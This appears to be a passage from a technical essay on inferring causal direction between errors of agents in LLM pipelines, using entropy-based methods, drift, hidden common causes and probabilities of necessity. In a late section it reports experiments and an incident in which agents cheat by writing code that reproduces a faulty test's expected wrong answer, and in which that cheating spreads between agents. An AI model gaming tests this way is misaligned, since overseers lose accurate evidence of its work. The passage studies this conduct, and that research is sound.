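|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise score | 0.881 | 0.842 | B to A | Second pipeline only |
| Total score | 1.350 | 1.793 | A to B | First pipeline only |

Because the tables are identical, each score gives the same answer for both pipelines and is wrong for one of them. The noise score's answer also depends on a small difference, since it would point to A if B's own error rate in the first pipeline were 28% instead of 30%.

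Both ratios are above 0.8 here, so the check on the log correctly leads the investigator to report no direction. A slightly different example passes the check but still misleads. Suppose A again errs in 10% of runs and its errors always spread, but B errs by itself in only 10% of the remaining runs. The noise is 0.469 bits from A to B and 0.998 bits from B to A, and the total scores are 0.938 and 1.699. Both measures clearly indicate A as the cause, with noise well below the limit.

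The same table could come from a writer (B) that errs in 19% of runs and a checker (A) whose only possible error is to approve a bad draft. If the checker misses about 53% of the bad drafts, the counts are identical. Both scores would then favor the wrong direction, in which the checker's errors cause the writer's. The low-noise assumption is false for this pipeline, since the true direction needs almost 1 bit of noise, but nothing in the log shows this. The check can show that neither direction has low noise, but it can't confirm that a low-noise direction is the true one.

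### Randomness in model calls

The noise E includes differences between tasks, so even a component that never behaves randomly can appear noisy in a log.

A pipeline with no randomness of its own can look noisy if its log leaves out what a stage produced. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a pipeline that retrieves passages from documents about medical devices and has a language model judge whether they meet a requirement. With the hardware model and settings fixed, repeating the whole process gave identical output at every stage. The 776 judgments were "Satisfied" 380 times, "Not satisfied" 40 times and "Cannot determine" 356 times. If the log recorded only that retrieval had worked, and not what it had found, these labels would have an entropy of 1.24 bits, which is 78% of the maximum for three labels.

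Experiments that repeat the same input leave out these differences between tasks. They measure only the component's own randomness, so the noise in a real log will usually be larger.

The most familiar source of randomness is *sampling*. A language model computes a score z for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. The probability of a token is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called the *temperature* (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, they have about 69% and 31% at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%.

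Developers often can't turn this randomness off. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the temperature setting, and that a gateway for reaching them accepts the setting without warning that it has no effect. A log could therefore record a temperature of 0 for a call that used ordinary sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that fixing the random seed, where possible, makes the draws repeatable but does not remove numerical differences in the probabilities.

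Those numerical differences are the reason that a model on a provider's servers can vary even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause:

1. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.
2. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The size of the batch can change how the software splits up its sums, and so the order of the additions.
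3. The number of other users varies, so the same request can produce slightly different token scores from one moment to the next.
4. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

Other shortcuts have a similar effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines servers that reuse stored parts of earlier calculations. A request can give a different answer with the stored part than without it, even when the server is handling no other requests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent with an obvious next step should therefore be more repeatable than one choosing between two plausible tools.

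Suzuki measured the result in October 2026 by sending 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments, five times in a day. Each deployment was one of seven models reached through a particular provider's service. Eight refused a temperature of 0 and four accepted the setting but ignored it, so most of the variation may come from ordinary sampling. The table shows, for some of them and for Suzuki's own server, how many of the 70 prompts had any difference between runs:

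| Deployment | Label | Passages cited | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An investigator who represented each output only by its label would find little randomness in these models. Even for GPT-6 Luna on Azure, the least consistent deployment, two runs of the same prompt gave different labels only 13.7% of the time on average. But for most deployments, the full output varied on every prompt.

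Suzuki also tested batching directly by having eight senders use one server at the same time, with and without software that makes the result independent of the batch. Without the software, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label varied on 5. With it, neither varied, but the run took 18% longer. A developer who runs an open model can choose whether to use such software, but one who uses a commercial service usually depends on the provider's choice.

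Agents that take many steps are less stable than these single judgments. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks five times, at temperature 0 where that setting was available. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose similar types of action each time, but in a different order, so a variable that records which tools an agent used should have less noise than one that records their order. This variation also complicates replay, since a run restored from a snapshot may diverge from the original even if nobody changes anything.

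### Tools, web pages and ordinary programs

Tools also add noise. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes timing failures, in which a result arrives late or never, from content failures, in which it arrives but is wrong or unusable. Timing failures are usually easy to find in a log, but a log may show no sign that a plausible value is wrong.

Explicit failures can be rare. In *EmailBench* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks, 4 of 1,170 tool calls by Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, as did 24 of 743 by a version of GPT-5.4. A flag marking these failures has an entropy of only 0.03 bits for Sonnet and 0.21 bits for GPT-5.4. But the counts include only errors that the interface reported. A call that reports no error can still return incomplete data or perform the wrong operation, and Sonnet completed a much smaller share of the tasks than one might expect from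 its 99.7% success rate for calls.

Web pages also change while the agent stays the same. *EverydayBench* (2026) judged a fixed set of agents' answers against the live pages they cited, and repeated this 20 and 30 days later. A claim about a price or an available date could be correct when the agent made it but unsupported when the judge checked. The ranking of the agents stayed largely stable, but an investigator could see a different error flag for the same answer depending on the date of the check.

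It is hard to tell how much noise the web adds to individual runs. *PersonaTrail* (2026) repeated tests on live websites three times at temperature 0, and the standard deviation of the scores was at most 1.4 percentage points. The paper attributes the variation mainly to changes in the websites, though the models may have contributed. The scores are averages over many tasks, so a task that succeeded only in the first run could cancel out one that succeeded only in the second. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists the user's location, the time of day and brief changes on the server as further reasons two runs can differ.

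Ordinary programs can have almost no noise. In Suzuki's pipeline, the program that extracts text from digital documents gave identical results for all 294 documents, even when it processed many at once. Scanned pages needed a model to read them, and without the protection against batching effects, the text changed for 13 of 42 documents. Rebuilding the same approximate search index in Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, also changed the results of 3 out of 33 queries.

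A parser or a router with fixed rules is the best case for the low-noise assumption, because it can merge inputs without adding noise, as the method requires. A parser, which checks the format of a message, may reject many different malformed messages with the same error, and a router may send several kinds of request to the same agent. A program that only copies its input still produces a tie between the two causal directions. However, developers can usually read the code of a parser or router to see what influences what. They are more likely to need a statistical method for the agents, which have much more noise.

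### When the pipeline changes

All these calculations assume that every run in the log comes from the same probability distribution. Deployed pipelines rarely stay the same for long, because developers edit prompts, add tools and switch models. These gradual changes, known as *drift*, can reverse the inferred causal direction even if the true direction stays the same.

Suppose the retriever errs in 10% of runs in both months. In March, the writer errs in 80% of the runs with a retrieval error and 5% of the others. In April, after an edit to the writer's prompt, the rates are 70% and 20%. As in the earlier examples, the noise score indicates the retriever as the cause in March but the writer in April. If the log contains equally many runs from both months, the noise score indicates the retriever, with 1.06 bits against 1.13 for the writer. If it contains twice as many from April, the score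 narrowly indicates the writer, with 1.096 bits against 1.100 for the retriever. The result therefore depends on which period the investigator includes in the log. The total score indicates the retriever each time, but it can be wrong in other pipelines, as in the example of agents A and B.

Developers can record their own changes, but changes by the model's provider are harder to notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update a model's weights, its safety policies and the servers that run it without changing the address that customers use. It also cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that customers may not receive the model described in the provider's documentation.

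Several recent measurements suggest that fixing the model's name is not enough:

- Suzuki found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of every prompt within a day. On the next day, one or two of the 70 labels had changed, depending on the service used, although the model's identifier had not.
- *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude 4.6 model whose provider promises not to change its weights or configuration. One component of the model's measured bias halved over time, while another stayed exactly the same.
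- *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o. It found a strong effect over eight repetitions in May 2026 and none in eight repetitions in June. The paper blames a silent update, but this is a single case and nobody outside the provider can confirm the cause.

An investigator must separate such changes from ordinary variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions tests of OpenAI models from 2023 in which outputs from the same version disagreed with each other 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. A smaller difference between two periods would be weak evidence of an update.

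*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift for systems that use language models. It is the probability that two consecutive versions give different outcomes for the same request:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)].

Here x is a request, and gₜ(x) is the type of outcome version t produces, such as answering or passing the request to a person. The measure doesn't detect a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. Estimating it also requires sending the same requests to both versions, which is impossible with old logs alone. An investigator could instead compare the joint tables from different weeks, but a change in what users ask for could look the same as a change in the model.

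The safest approach is to analyse each version separately, but this leaves fewer runs for each analysis. If 1,000 runs are split equally across four versions, each has 250, and the noise score needed about 300 for a reliable answer even in the favourable example with error rates of 80% and 5%. Suzuki recommends recording the service used to reach the model, the settings of the software that runs it and the type of hardware, because a model can behave differently under the same name. Without these records, the investigator may not be able to tell which runs belong to which version.

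If only the writer changes and the retriever's error rate stays the same, the writer's version becomes part of the writer's noise. An update that changes both components is a more serious problem because it can make their errors rise and fall together even if neither influences the other.

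## Shared causes that the logs do not record

Many things, such as a model update, can affect two agents at once. Any that are missing from the log become hidden common causes, and the entropic comparison may then indicate that one agent influenced the other when neither did.

### What the agents in one pipeline share

Agents that work on the same task have much in common:

| Shared by the agents | How it can make errors coincide | What a log could record |
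|---|---|---|
| Task | An ambiguous question misleads every agent that reads it | Its text and type, but only an estimate of its difficulty |
| Base model | The agents have the same gaps in their knowledge | The model's name, but not its gaps |
| Prompts | Two agents follow the same faulty instruction | The full text, or at least a version number |
| Memory | Two agents read the same false entry | Which entry each agent read, and when |
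| Tools | A search tool gives several agents outdated pages | The queries and results, but not that the pages are outdated |
| Servers | An outage interrupts several agents | Error messages and times, but often not their common origin |

A cause has to vary between runs to produce a correlation. If every run uses the same model, the model's name has zero entropy, so recording it can't explain why two components fail together. But tasks vary in whether they expose one of the model's weaknesses. Suppose the retriever and the writer share a model that confuses financial years with calendar years. Both will tend to go wrong on questions about firms whose financial year ends in June, but not on other questions. The hidden cause is then a combination of the question and the model, and an ordinary log has no field for it.

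*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) discusses this risk for an investment pipeline with 21 agents that construct portfolios by different methods, and one that acts as chief investment officer. If all the agents use the same language model, they may miss the errors they share when they review each other's work, and portfolios built by 21 apparently different methods could all depend on the same hidden bet. The paper recommends using models from several developers and adding ordinary optimisation programs that don't use a language model.

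### How often language models fail together

Several recent studies have measured how strongly language models' errors are correlated. One method takes multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong answer. With three wrong options, two models choosing at random would agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more agreement. In an extreme case, two Llama models, one based on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and also between more accurate models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites an agreement rate of roughly 60% across more than 350 models.

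Agreement on wrong answers can overstate what two models share, because some wrong answers are common across models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating how often other models give the same wrong answer. It also separates the choice of wrong answer from *joint failure*, the probability that both models are wrong given that at least one is. Joint failure is the relevant measure for error flags, because they don't record the wrong answer.

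Using models from different developers may not make agents' errors much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. Some of the correlation comes from the events, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but such a surprise is also a shared cause that the log may omit.

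These studies compare models that work separately, so their errors can't have spread from one to another. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) also examined agents that communicate. Agents that passed answers along a chain or debated them often had more strongly correlated errors than agents that answered alone. Agents built on models from the same family also tended to fail together. The correlation was much stronger on two tests of factual knowledge and truthfulness than on tests of mathematics and reasoning. A pipeline's log shows a single correlation that combines the effects of communication and shared weaknesses.

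### An arrow between agents that never interact

Suppose that agents A and B work on the same tasks but never see each other's output, and that 30% of the tasks are hard. A errs on 60% of the hard tasks and B on 70%, and each errs on 5% of the easy ones. Within each group of tasks, their errors are independent. In 4,000 runs we would expect these counts:

| Tasks | Both wrong | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Both correct |
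|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (1,200) | 504 | 216 | 336 | 144 |
| Easy (2,800) | 7 | 133 | 133 | 2,527 |
| All (4,000) | 511 | 349 | 469 | 2,671 |

An investigator whose log omits difficulty sees only the last row. B errs in 59% of the runs where A errs and in 15% of the others. When at least one agent is wrong, both are wrong 38% of the time, compared with 13% if they had the same overall error rates but no shared cause. The entropic scores, in bits, are:

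| Rule | A causes B | B causes A | Direction indicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise score | 1.359 | 1.380 | A to B |
| Total score | 2.110 | 2.184 | A to B |

Both scores wrongly indicate that A's errors cause B's. A developer who trusted them would expect repairing A to lower B's error rate from 24.5% to 14.9%, but the rate would not change. The scores can't indicate that neither component affects the other, because they only compare the two directions. The direction they indicate merely reflects the error rates. If A had erred on 70% of the hard tasks and B on 60%, both scores would have pointed from B to A.

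The rough check from the previous section would have stopped the investigator here, because the largest conditional entropy is 0.97 bits in one direction and almost 1 bit in the other, both above the 0.8-bit limit for a flag. But other hidden causes can pass the check. Suppose an outage hits 10% of runs and always makes both agents fail. In the remaining runs, A never fails and B fails 10% of the time. This produces the same table as the earlier pipeline, in which A errs in 10% of runs and its errors always spread to B. The comparison therefore gives the same clear answer, that A causes B, although neither agent affects the other.

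Recording the hidden cause, task difficulty, solves the problem. B errs on 70% of hard tasks and 5% of easy tasks, whether or not A errs. An independence test within each group would show no link between A's errors and B's, so there would be no causal direction to determine.

However, a task's difficulty is hard to record accurately. Suppose a judge labels each task as hard or easy and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the agents err. Among tasks labelled hard, B would still err in 69% of the runs where A errs and in 45% of the others. Among tasks labelled easy, the figures would be 29% and 6%. The mislabelled tasks leave a dependence that looks like influence between the agents. The judge also has to assess difficulty without looking at whether A and B failed, because a label based on their errors could itself create a dependence.

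### A simulation with a weak hidden cause

Compton and colleagues (2020) tested how well the entropic method works when a hidden common cause has limited entropy, which they call light confounding. In their simulations, X always influences Y. They gave the noise at most 2 bits of entropy, added a hidden variable L that influences both X and Y, and raised L's entropy in six steps from 0.5 to 3 bits. The distributions linking the variables were random.

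A hidden cause with t bits of entropy reduced accuracy about as much as t extra bits of ordinary noise. For example, the method did about as well with 2 bits of noise and a 1-bit hidden cause as with 3 bits of noise and no hidden cause. Compton and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates hidden causes as long as the combined entropy of the noise and the hidden cause isn't very close to log n, where n is the smaller number of states.

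This result doesn't apply to agents A and B, because in every simulated pair one variable caused the other. The simulation measured how often the method found the direction of influence, not how often it would report an influence between variables that have none. Its own limit would also exclude the example, because the difficulty of a task has an entropy of 0.881 bits and log n is only 1 bit for an error flag, which leaves almost no room for noise. The simulation is more relevant to an investigator who already knows from the messages that one of two agents influenced the other, although it included no error flags.

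### Searching for a simple common cause

Some of the researchers who developed entropic causal inference also devised a way to look for hidden common causes, described in *Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference* (Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2020). They consider an unrecorded variable Z that explains the whole dependence between X and Y, meaning that X and Y are independent once Z is fixed, as the errors of A and B are once difficulty is fixed. Such a Z always exists, because it could be a copy of X, so they look for the lowest entropy it can have, called the *common entropy* of X and Y. If this is low enough, they infer that a hidden common cause produced the dependence and that neither variable influences the other.

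Their algorithm, LatentSearch, approximates the common entropy as follows:

1. Choose how many values Z may have, and start with random probabilities q(z|x, y) of each value z for every combination of x and y.
2. Use these probabilities and the observed table to calculate q(z|x), q(z|y) and q(z).
3. Replace q(z|x, y) by q(z|x) q(z|y) / q(z)^(1−β), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1 for each combination of x and y.
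4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

The procedure looks for a low value of

I(X; Y|Z) + βH(Z).

The first term is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures the dependence that remains between X and Y once Z is known. β sets how much weight the entropy of Z, H(Z), has in the sum. Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that the algorithm can settle only at stationary points of this sum, which need not include its minimum. They therefore run it from several starting points and with different values of β. Among the results whose remaining dependence is at most 0.001, they take the lowest H(Z). If that value is at most 0.8 times the smaller of H(X) and H(Y), they infer a hidden common cause and no direct influence. Otherwise they infer direct influence, but can't tell whether there is also a hidden common cause.

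#### Assumptions and guarantees

The inference requires that the joint entropy of all hidden common causes is below the threshold. It also requires that X does not influence Y only through an unrecorded intermediate variable with low entropy, because such a variable would explain the dependence as simply as a common cause. Agent pipelines can easily violate this second assumption. If a checker sends the next agent only "approve" or "reject" and the log omits that message, the intermediate variable has at most 1 bit of entropy, no matter how many types of error the investigator distinguishes in the two agents.

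The strongest theorem concerns the number of values Z can take instead of its entropy. If X and Y are independent given a Z with k values, their joint table is a sum of k tables, each with rows proportional to one another. The joint table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows, is then at most k. If X influences Y, a randomly drawn model almost surely produces a table of full rank. A hidden cause with fewer values than either X or Y can therefore be recognised from exact probabilities. This covers hidden causes with up to nine values when each agent has ten error types, but none when each agent has only an error flag, because a variable with one value is a constant and cannot cause anything.

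Kocaoglu and colleagues prove a result about the entropy of Z only for two-valued variables, and only in the limit as the hidden cause's entropy approaches zero. The general case is still a conjecture.

#### Results and the choice of threshold

The factor of 0.8 comes from experiments. In most of the Tübingen pairs, where one variable is known to cause the other, the common entropy was at least 0.8 times the smaller of the two variables' entropies. On simulated data, the same threshold distinguished pairs with only a hidden common cause from pairs that also had a direct influence, even when the hidden cause's entropy was about half of log n.

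The best threshold varied with the data. In simulations in the first version of the work, *Entropic Latent Variable Discovery* (Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2018), it was 1 bit less than the smaller entropy. A threshold of half the smaller entropy missed the hidden common causes when the variables had many states. The 1-bit rule would be useless for error flags, because a flag has at most 1 bit of entropy, so the threshold would be zero or negative.

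The 2018 paper also applied the method to eight attributes of about 45,000 people in the Adult census dataset, deleting the link between two attributes whenever a simple Z could explain it. With a factor of 0.8, the remaining links matched those found by an established method in all but one case. With a factor of 1, no links remained, as expected, since a copy of either attribute always explains the dependence between the two. The paper acknowledges that the result is sensitive to both thresholds and leaves the choice of threshold for future work.

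Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the 2020 paper, raised similar concerns. One doubted that a method with so many hand-set parameters would be generally usable, and asked why the paper did not test its assumption that hidden causes are simple. Another pointed out that small samples also distort estimates of common entropy.

#### What the method would conclude about error flags

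For two flags, no search is necessary. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *The most likely common cause*, derive the lowest-entropy Z for two-valued variables directly. When the flags are positively correlated, Z needs only two values. The probability of one of them is either

P(A correct) × P(B correct) / P(both correct) or P(A wrong) × P(B wrong) / P(both wrong),

whichever gives Z the lower entropy. In the example with hard and easy tasks, the first expression is 0.785 × 0.755 / 0.668 ≈ 0.888, which gives an entropy of 0.507 bits. The second gives 0.978 bits. The common entropy is therefore 0.507 bits, below the threshold of 0.8 × 0.751 ≈ 0.601, and the method correctly infers a hidden common cause.

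The same calculation for the outage and for the two versions of the retriever and writer gives mixed results:

| Pipeline | True structure | Common entropy | Threshold | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, hard and easy tasks | Hidden common cause | 0.507 | 0.601 | Hidden common cause |
| A and B, outage | Hidden common cause | 0.469 | 0.375 | Direct influence |
| Retriever and writer, 80% and 5% | Retriever causes writer | 0.398 | 0.375 | Direct influence |
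| Retriever and writer, 70% and 20% | Retriever causes writer | 0.337 | 0.375 | Hidden common cause |

The percentages are the writer's error rates with and without a retrieval error. The method misses the outage because A fails exactly when the outage occurs. The hidden cause then has as much entropy as A's own flag, so the method doesn't count it as simple. The method also gets the last row wrong. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan note that weakly correlated variables have a common entropy close to zero, so the method tends to attribute any weak influence to a hidden cause.

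Even when the inference is right, the Z it finds may not resemble the real cause. In the example of hard and easy tasks, the inferred Z splits the runs into 11% in which both agents always fail and 89% in which they fail independently, at rates of 12% and 15%. In fact, 30% of the tasks are hard, and neither agent always fails on them. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan argue that such a mixture of certain and uncertain effects is unrealistic unless there is prior reason to expect it. An investigator shouldn't read the inferred Z as a description of what went wrong.

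Common entropy can be used more safely, and without a threshold, to rule out a proposed explanation. Any recorded variable that fully explains a dependence must have at least as much entropy as the common entropy. If the log for A and B showed outages in 5% of runs, the outage flag would have an entropy of only 0.286 bits, so outages couldn't explain the whole correlation. A variable with enough entropy isn't necessarily the right explanation, though. Kocaoglu and colleagues use this lower bound to correct independence tests that wrongly remove links. On random graphs with ten variables and limited data, their method found the links much more accurately than the standard test-based method.

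### Keeping only the failed runs

Keeping only failed runs can make independent errors look related, as in the earlier example of rejected drafts. Suppose A and B err independently, each in 20% of runs, and a run fails if either errs. Of 1,000 runs, 360 fail: both agents err in 40, only A in 160 and only B in 160. If the developer deletes the successful runs, B errs in 20% of the remaining runs where A erred and in 100% of those where A did not, so A's errors seem to prevent B's.

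The entropic scores are tied in this symmetric case, but not if B errs in only 10% of runs. Explaining the failed runs then takes 0.469 bits of noise from A to B and 0.722 bits from B to A. The total scores are 1.332 and 1.662, respectively. Both rules therefore point from A to B, and the noise in that direction is below the 0.8-bit limit.

A negative correlation can be a warning of selection, since an error by one agent rarely prevents errors by another. But selection can also hide a positive correlation. In the example with hard and easy tasks, B erred in 59% of the runs where A erred and in 15% of the others. Among failed runs, these figures become 59% and 100%. A collection of only failures, such as the Who&When benchmark, therefore can't supply the table that the entropic method needs.

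Keeping a known fraction of the successful runs avoids the problem. If the developer keeps all failures and a random tenth of the successes, the investigator can count each success ten times and recover the original proportions. Compton and colleagues assume no selection bias, as do Kocaoglu and colleagues in their work on common entropy, so the investigator has to make this correction before either analysis.

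### Separating spread from shared disposition

An experimenter can break the connection between a hidden cause and the suspected one instead of inferring the hidden cause. If the experimenter decides which agents see another agent's error, differences in task difficulty or disposition can't explain why the agents that saw it behave differently.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which undesired behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been more inclined to cheat beforehand. The foundation says it is not yet clear how strongly the behaviour spread.

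*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on a similar question. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code that produced the expected wrong answer. In some experiments, the agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected.

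When teams worked without interference, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Like an ordinary log, this comparison alone doesn't rule out a shared cause. Teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that tempts one agent to cheat may tempt the others too.

In other experiments, Vaid wrote the record in advance and so controlled what each group of agents saw. One experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. With 78 agents in each group, the shares that cheated were:

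| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

The left column shows how often agents cheated without having seen a cheat, and the increase from the left column to the right is the effect of seeing one. The groups in each row used the same model, so a difference in disposition can't explain the increase. A log of the Luna agents that had seen a cheat would show almost all of them cheating, but it would not show that nearly half as many cheated without having seen one.

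The experiments also give an example of a hidden common cause in a prompt. Of 68 agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, though they worked alone and had an empty record. Another 68 agents had a prompt that left out that sentence but said they were part of a team, and 4 of them cheated. Suppose half of a pipeline's runs used the first prompt and half used the second, and that two agents cheated independently at these rates. One agent would then cheat in 40% of the runs where the other did and in 20% of the rest. An investigator whose log omitted the prompt version could easily mistake this correlation for imitation.

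The problem that agents work on can also be a shared cause. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, cheating spread on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated. If an investigator combined the logs from both problems without recording which problem each log came from, cheating would appear correlated between neighbours even if no agent had copied another.

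An investigator who has only logs can't control which outputs each component saw, but the pipeline may have randomized this while it ran. For example, a coordinator might decide at random whether B sees A's draft before starting work, and the log might record each decision. The investigator could then compare B's error rate with and without the draft, using only the runs in which A erred. Hard tasks would be equally common in both groups, apart from chance differences, so a clear difference in error rates would be evidence that A's errors influence B. This comparison requires no assumption about the entropy of the noise.

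## From a causal graph to the origin of one incident

Even if the causal graph correctly includes an arrow from retriever to writer, the retriever may not have caused a particular wrong answer, because the writer sometimes errs even with the right passage. In the pipeline where the writer errs in 80% of runs with a retrieval error and 5% of other runs, both components err in 80 of 1,000 runs. In some of those 80, the writer might have erred even if the retriever had sent the right passage.

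### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* as the chance that an effect would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both did happen. For the two error flags R and W it is

PN = P(W would be 0 if R were 0 | R = 1, W = 1).

No log contains this frequency, because no run shows what the writer would have done with the other passage. But the logged frequencies limit its possible values, provided that nothing unrecorded affects both flags. In 1,000 runs, the retriever errs 100 times, and the writer errs in 80 of those 100 runs. With the right passage, the writer would have erred in about 5 of them, since its error rate is 5% when the retriever is right. If all 5 are among the 80 failures, then 75 of those failures depended on the retriever's error. If all 5 are among the 20 runs where the writer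 was correct, then all 80 failures did. The probability of necessity therefore lies between 75/80 ≈ 0.94 and 1.

Write a for the writer's error rate after a retrieval error and b for its rate otherwise, with a larger than b. Tian and Pearl's general result is then

(a − b)/a ≤ PN ≤ min(a, 1 − b)/a.

They prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions. The lower bound equals 1 − b/a, so it exceeds one half whenever the suspected cause more than doubles the risk. Courts have often used a doubled risk as a criterion for legal responsibility. Here a retrieval error multiplies the risk by 16, so the range is narrow. With error rates of 50% and 30%, the range would run from 0.4 to 1, so an investigator couldn't say whether the retriever probably caused the failure.

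One further assumption, *monotonicity*, reduces the range to its lower end. It requires that a retrieval error never prevents a writing error. This is plausible for many pipelines, but it fails when one error cancels another. For example, if the planner mistakenly asks for the 2024 report and the retriever mistakenly fetches the 2023 one, the user may get the right figure.

The condition about unrecorded causes is more important. Agents A and B from the earlier example never interact, but both fail more often on hard tasks. B errs in 59% of the runs where A errs and in 15% of the others. An investigator who ignored difficulty would calculate a probability of necessity of at least 0.75, while the true value is 0. If the investigator allows for hidden causes, the frequencies are compatible with any value from 0 to 1. In an experiment that repaired A, B's error rate would stay at 24.5%. Combining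 that result with the log narrows the range to between 0 and 0.68, or to exactly 0 under monotonicity.

### Why the least-noise model gives an answer that the data do not

The entropic method appears to avoid this uncertainty because its least-noise model assigns a probability to every possible response of the writer. When both components erred, either the writer was following the passage, so the retriever's error was necessary, or the writer would have been wrong with any passage. The probability of necessity is the share of these cases in which the writer was following the passage.

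In the least-noise model for error rates of 80% and 5%, the writer reverses the passage in 5% of runs, and there are no runs in which it would err whatever the passage said, so the probability of necessity is exactly 1. In the more natural but noisier model, the writer would err in those 5% of runs whatever the passage said, and the probability is 0.94.

The more natural model may well be the true one. Suppose a fifth of the tasks are hard and the retriever errs equally often on hard and easy tasks. On hard tasks, the writer always errs after a retrieval error and errs 25% of the time otherwise. On easy tasks, the corresponding rates are 75% and 0%. The averages across all tasks are again 80% and 5%. Within each group, Tian and Pearl's two bounds coincide, so the probability that the writer would not have erred without the retrieval error is 0.75 for hard tasks and 1 for easy ones. This probability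 averages 0.94 over all the runs in which both components erred, so the least-noise model's answer of 1 is wrong. For a particular failure of this kind on a hard task, there is a 25% chance that the writer would have erred anyway.

Recording the task's difficulty therefore narrows the range without any assumption about entropy. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) similarly uses partial knowledge of the causal graph to tighten such bounds.

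With error rates of 50% and 30%, the principle of least noise doesn't even select a model. Two models fit the table equally well and have the same entropy:

| Writer's response | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the passage | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Always correct | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0.3 |
| Reverses the passage | 0.3 | 0 |
| Noise entropy | 1.485 bits | 1.485 bits |
| Probability of necessity | 1 | 0.4 |

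In the first model, the retriever caused every failure that followed a retrieval error, while in the second, most of those failures would have happened anyway. A small change in the data breaks the tie between the models. If the writer erred after 51% of retrieval errors, the least-noise model would give a probability of 1 that the retriever caused such a failure, and at 49% it would give 0.39. With 100 retrieval errors in the log, chance alone moves the observed rate by about five percentage points either way.

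It follows from the four responses that entropy is lowest when the model matches the most common result after a retrieval error with the most common result without one. If retrieval errors push the writer's error rate from below 50% to above it, these two results differ, so the least-noise model includes as many writers that follow the passage as possible, and the probability of necessity takes its upper limit. If both error rates are on the same side of 50%, the probability of necessity takes its lower limit. Whether a rate is above or below 50% does not depend on what happened in a particular run.

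Kocaoglu and colleagues, who invented the method, state that even when the causal direction is known, several combinations of function and noise fit the data, and there is no way to tell which one is true.

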